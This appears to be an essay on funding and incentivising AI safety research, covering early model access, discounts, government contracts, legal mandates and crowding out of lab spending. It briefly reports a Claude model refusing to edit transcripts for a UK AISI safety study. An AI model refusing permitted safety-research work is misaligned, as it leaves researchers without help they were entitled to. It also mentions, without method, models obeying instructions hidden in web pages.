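When AI does the research, access to the best model is a resource much like money. A lab could steer research toward safety by giving safety researchers a new model before anyone else outside the lab, or by charging them less for it. A government could require labs to do either.

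Halving the price would let the £1 million grant pay for nearly 80 agents instead of 40, but they would be the same agents that everyone else uses. Early access would give safety researchers better agents than other outsiders have, for as long as the head start lasts. Amodei's waiting period would similarly let a lab's staff use a new model for safety work before using it to improve capabilities. Extending that permission to vetted outsiders would bring in people whose pay doesn't depend on the lab.

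Customers already want more service than Anthropic can supply, so each discounted hour uses chips that could have served someone paying full price. A lab that lets outsiders use a model early also takes some risk that they will misuse it or leak what it can do.

Some researchers need more access to models than ordinary users get. Interpretability researchers need to see a model's internals, which labs normally keep secret. Others need a version that will help with tasks the model would usually refuse. UK AISI staff had this problem when a Claude model wouldn't edit transcripts for a safety study. Researchers can freely examine the internals of models with downloadable weights, but those models are some months behind the best.

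A discount for safety work would also give people a reason to label other work as safety research. A lab can check these claims more easily than a grant-maker can, because it can see what people ask its models to do. But researchers looking for embarrassing faults in a lab's product may not want that lab to monitor their work or decide whether they keep their access. An independent body such as UK AISI could instead choose the researchers and inspect their records.

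There is little evidence on how much extra safety research any of this would produce. A lab could find out fairly cheaply by giving early access to a random half of qualified applicants and comparing what the two groups achieve by the time the model goes on general sale.

### Governments as customers and lawmakers

A government that buys AI services can make safety a condition of the contract, for instance by requiring an outside audit for hidden flaws or audited figures for how the company divides its compute. Clancy and colleagues think purchase contracts work best when the government is the main customer, as it is for weapons. Governments are not the main customers for AI. One that spent $1 billion a year with Anthropic would provide about 1.5% of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

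Large customers still have some influence. Price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. A buyer who can get a discount could probably get an audit instead. If banks and hospitals copied the government's terms, a lab would have to meet those terms for much more of its business.

A lab uses its newest models internally before it sells them, and some of the worst risks arise during that use. Contract terms that cover only the product would miss those risks, so the contract would also have to cover how the company behaves.

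A law can apply to every lab, including those that don't want government business. Several US states now require AI companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports these laws but argues that governments now have to go beyond transparency. A law that required labs to pass a difficult test would create demand for research, not just for policy writing, because a lab that couldn't pass would pay for a method that let it.

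American biofuel policy suggests that this is more likely to succeed when the technology already exists. Clancy and colleagues describe a 2007 law that required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of ethanol, both from corn and from the fibrous parts of plants. Producers already knew how to make corn ethanol on a large scale, and they met their targets through 2022. Making ethanol from fibrous material still required scientific advances, and production fell so far short that the government had to lower its targets repeatedly.

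Labs might be able to meet a legal duty to find planted flaws, as fuel producers met the corn ethanol mandate, because methods exist and people can measure their progress. They seem less likely to be able to meet a duty to prove that a far more capable system will stay under control. If they couldn't comply, the government would have to weaken the rule or stop them from training such systems. Stopping them would turn the safety standard into a limit on capability research, and Lifland points out that inspectors would then need to know about all of a lab's compute to be sure that the training had stopped.

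### Whether outside money adds to a lab's own

Suppose a government gives a lab $100 million for safety compute, and the lab cuts its own safety spending by $70 million. Total safety spending grows by only $30 million, and the lab has $70 million more to spend on anything it likes, including capability research. Economists call this crowding out. If the lab moved enough of its own safety money into capability research, the subsidy could speed up capabilities more than safety.

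Clancy and colleagues reason that two sources of money tend to replace each other when they pay for the same activity, and to reinforce each other when they pay for different ones. For example, an early grant can support exploration that nobody would risk for a prize, and a later prize can reward turning the findings into a working product. They also note that public money may be unnecessary where a company can expect large profits.

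Evidence from other industries is mixed but fairly encouraging. In 2000 the economists Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the existing studies and found that about a third reported public money replacing private money. More recently, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence budgets to test this and found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by about 5%. Clancy and colleagues cite work by Sabrina Howell showing that government grants help start-ups attract private investors, who take the grant as a sign of quality.

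These results may not carry over to AI safety. Companies add their own money to defence projects because they hope to sell what they develop, and investors fund start-ups for the same reason. Labs have much less hope of selling research into the rarest and largest harms, so they have less reason to follow a public grant with their own spending. No study seems to have measured how labs respond to public safety grants.

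The labs also fund outside research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support it. OpenAI's contribution is less than an hour and a half of its expected compute spending for 2026, so it can hardly have replaced much work inside the company. A likelier problem is that a lab could point to such gifts when people ask how much of its own resources go to safety.

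UK AISI could get some evidence on whether its grants crowded out other funding by checking what happened to the 41 shortlisted proposals that didn't get one. If labs or foundations later paid for most of those projects, they would probably have paid for many of the winners too, and the programme added less research than its budget suggests. If most of the 41 were never carried out, the grants probably funded research that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

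A government that pays a lab directly could require it to keep its own safety spending at the previous level. This is hard to enforce while audits may be wrong by several percentage points of a lab's compute, because the lab could make cuts too small for an audit to detect. Grants to universities and independent institutes carry less risk of this because the lab never receives the money, although it might still stop working on a topic they cover.

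The risk also depends on the problem. Labs have a commercial reason to stop their models from obeying instructions hidden in a web page, because customers notice when models do this. A prize for solving that problem would be easy to judge, but it would mostly pay for work the labs were going to do anyway. Labs have much less reason to study how to control systems they haven't built, or to pay outsiders to look for faults in their models. Money for those problems is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done, though the results are harder to measure.
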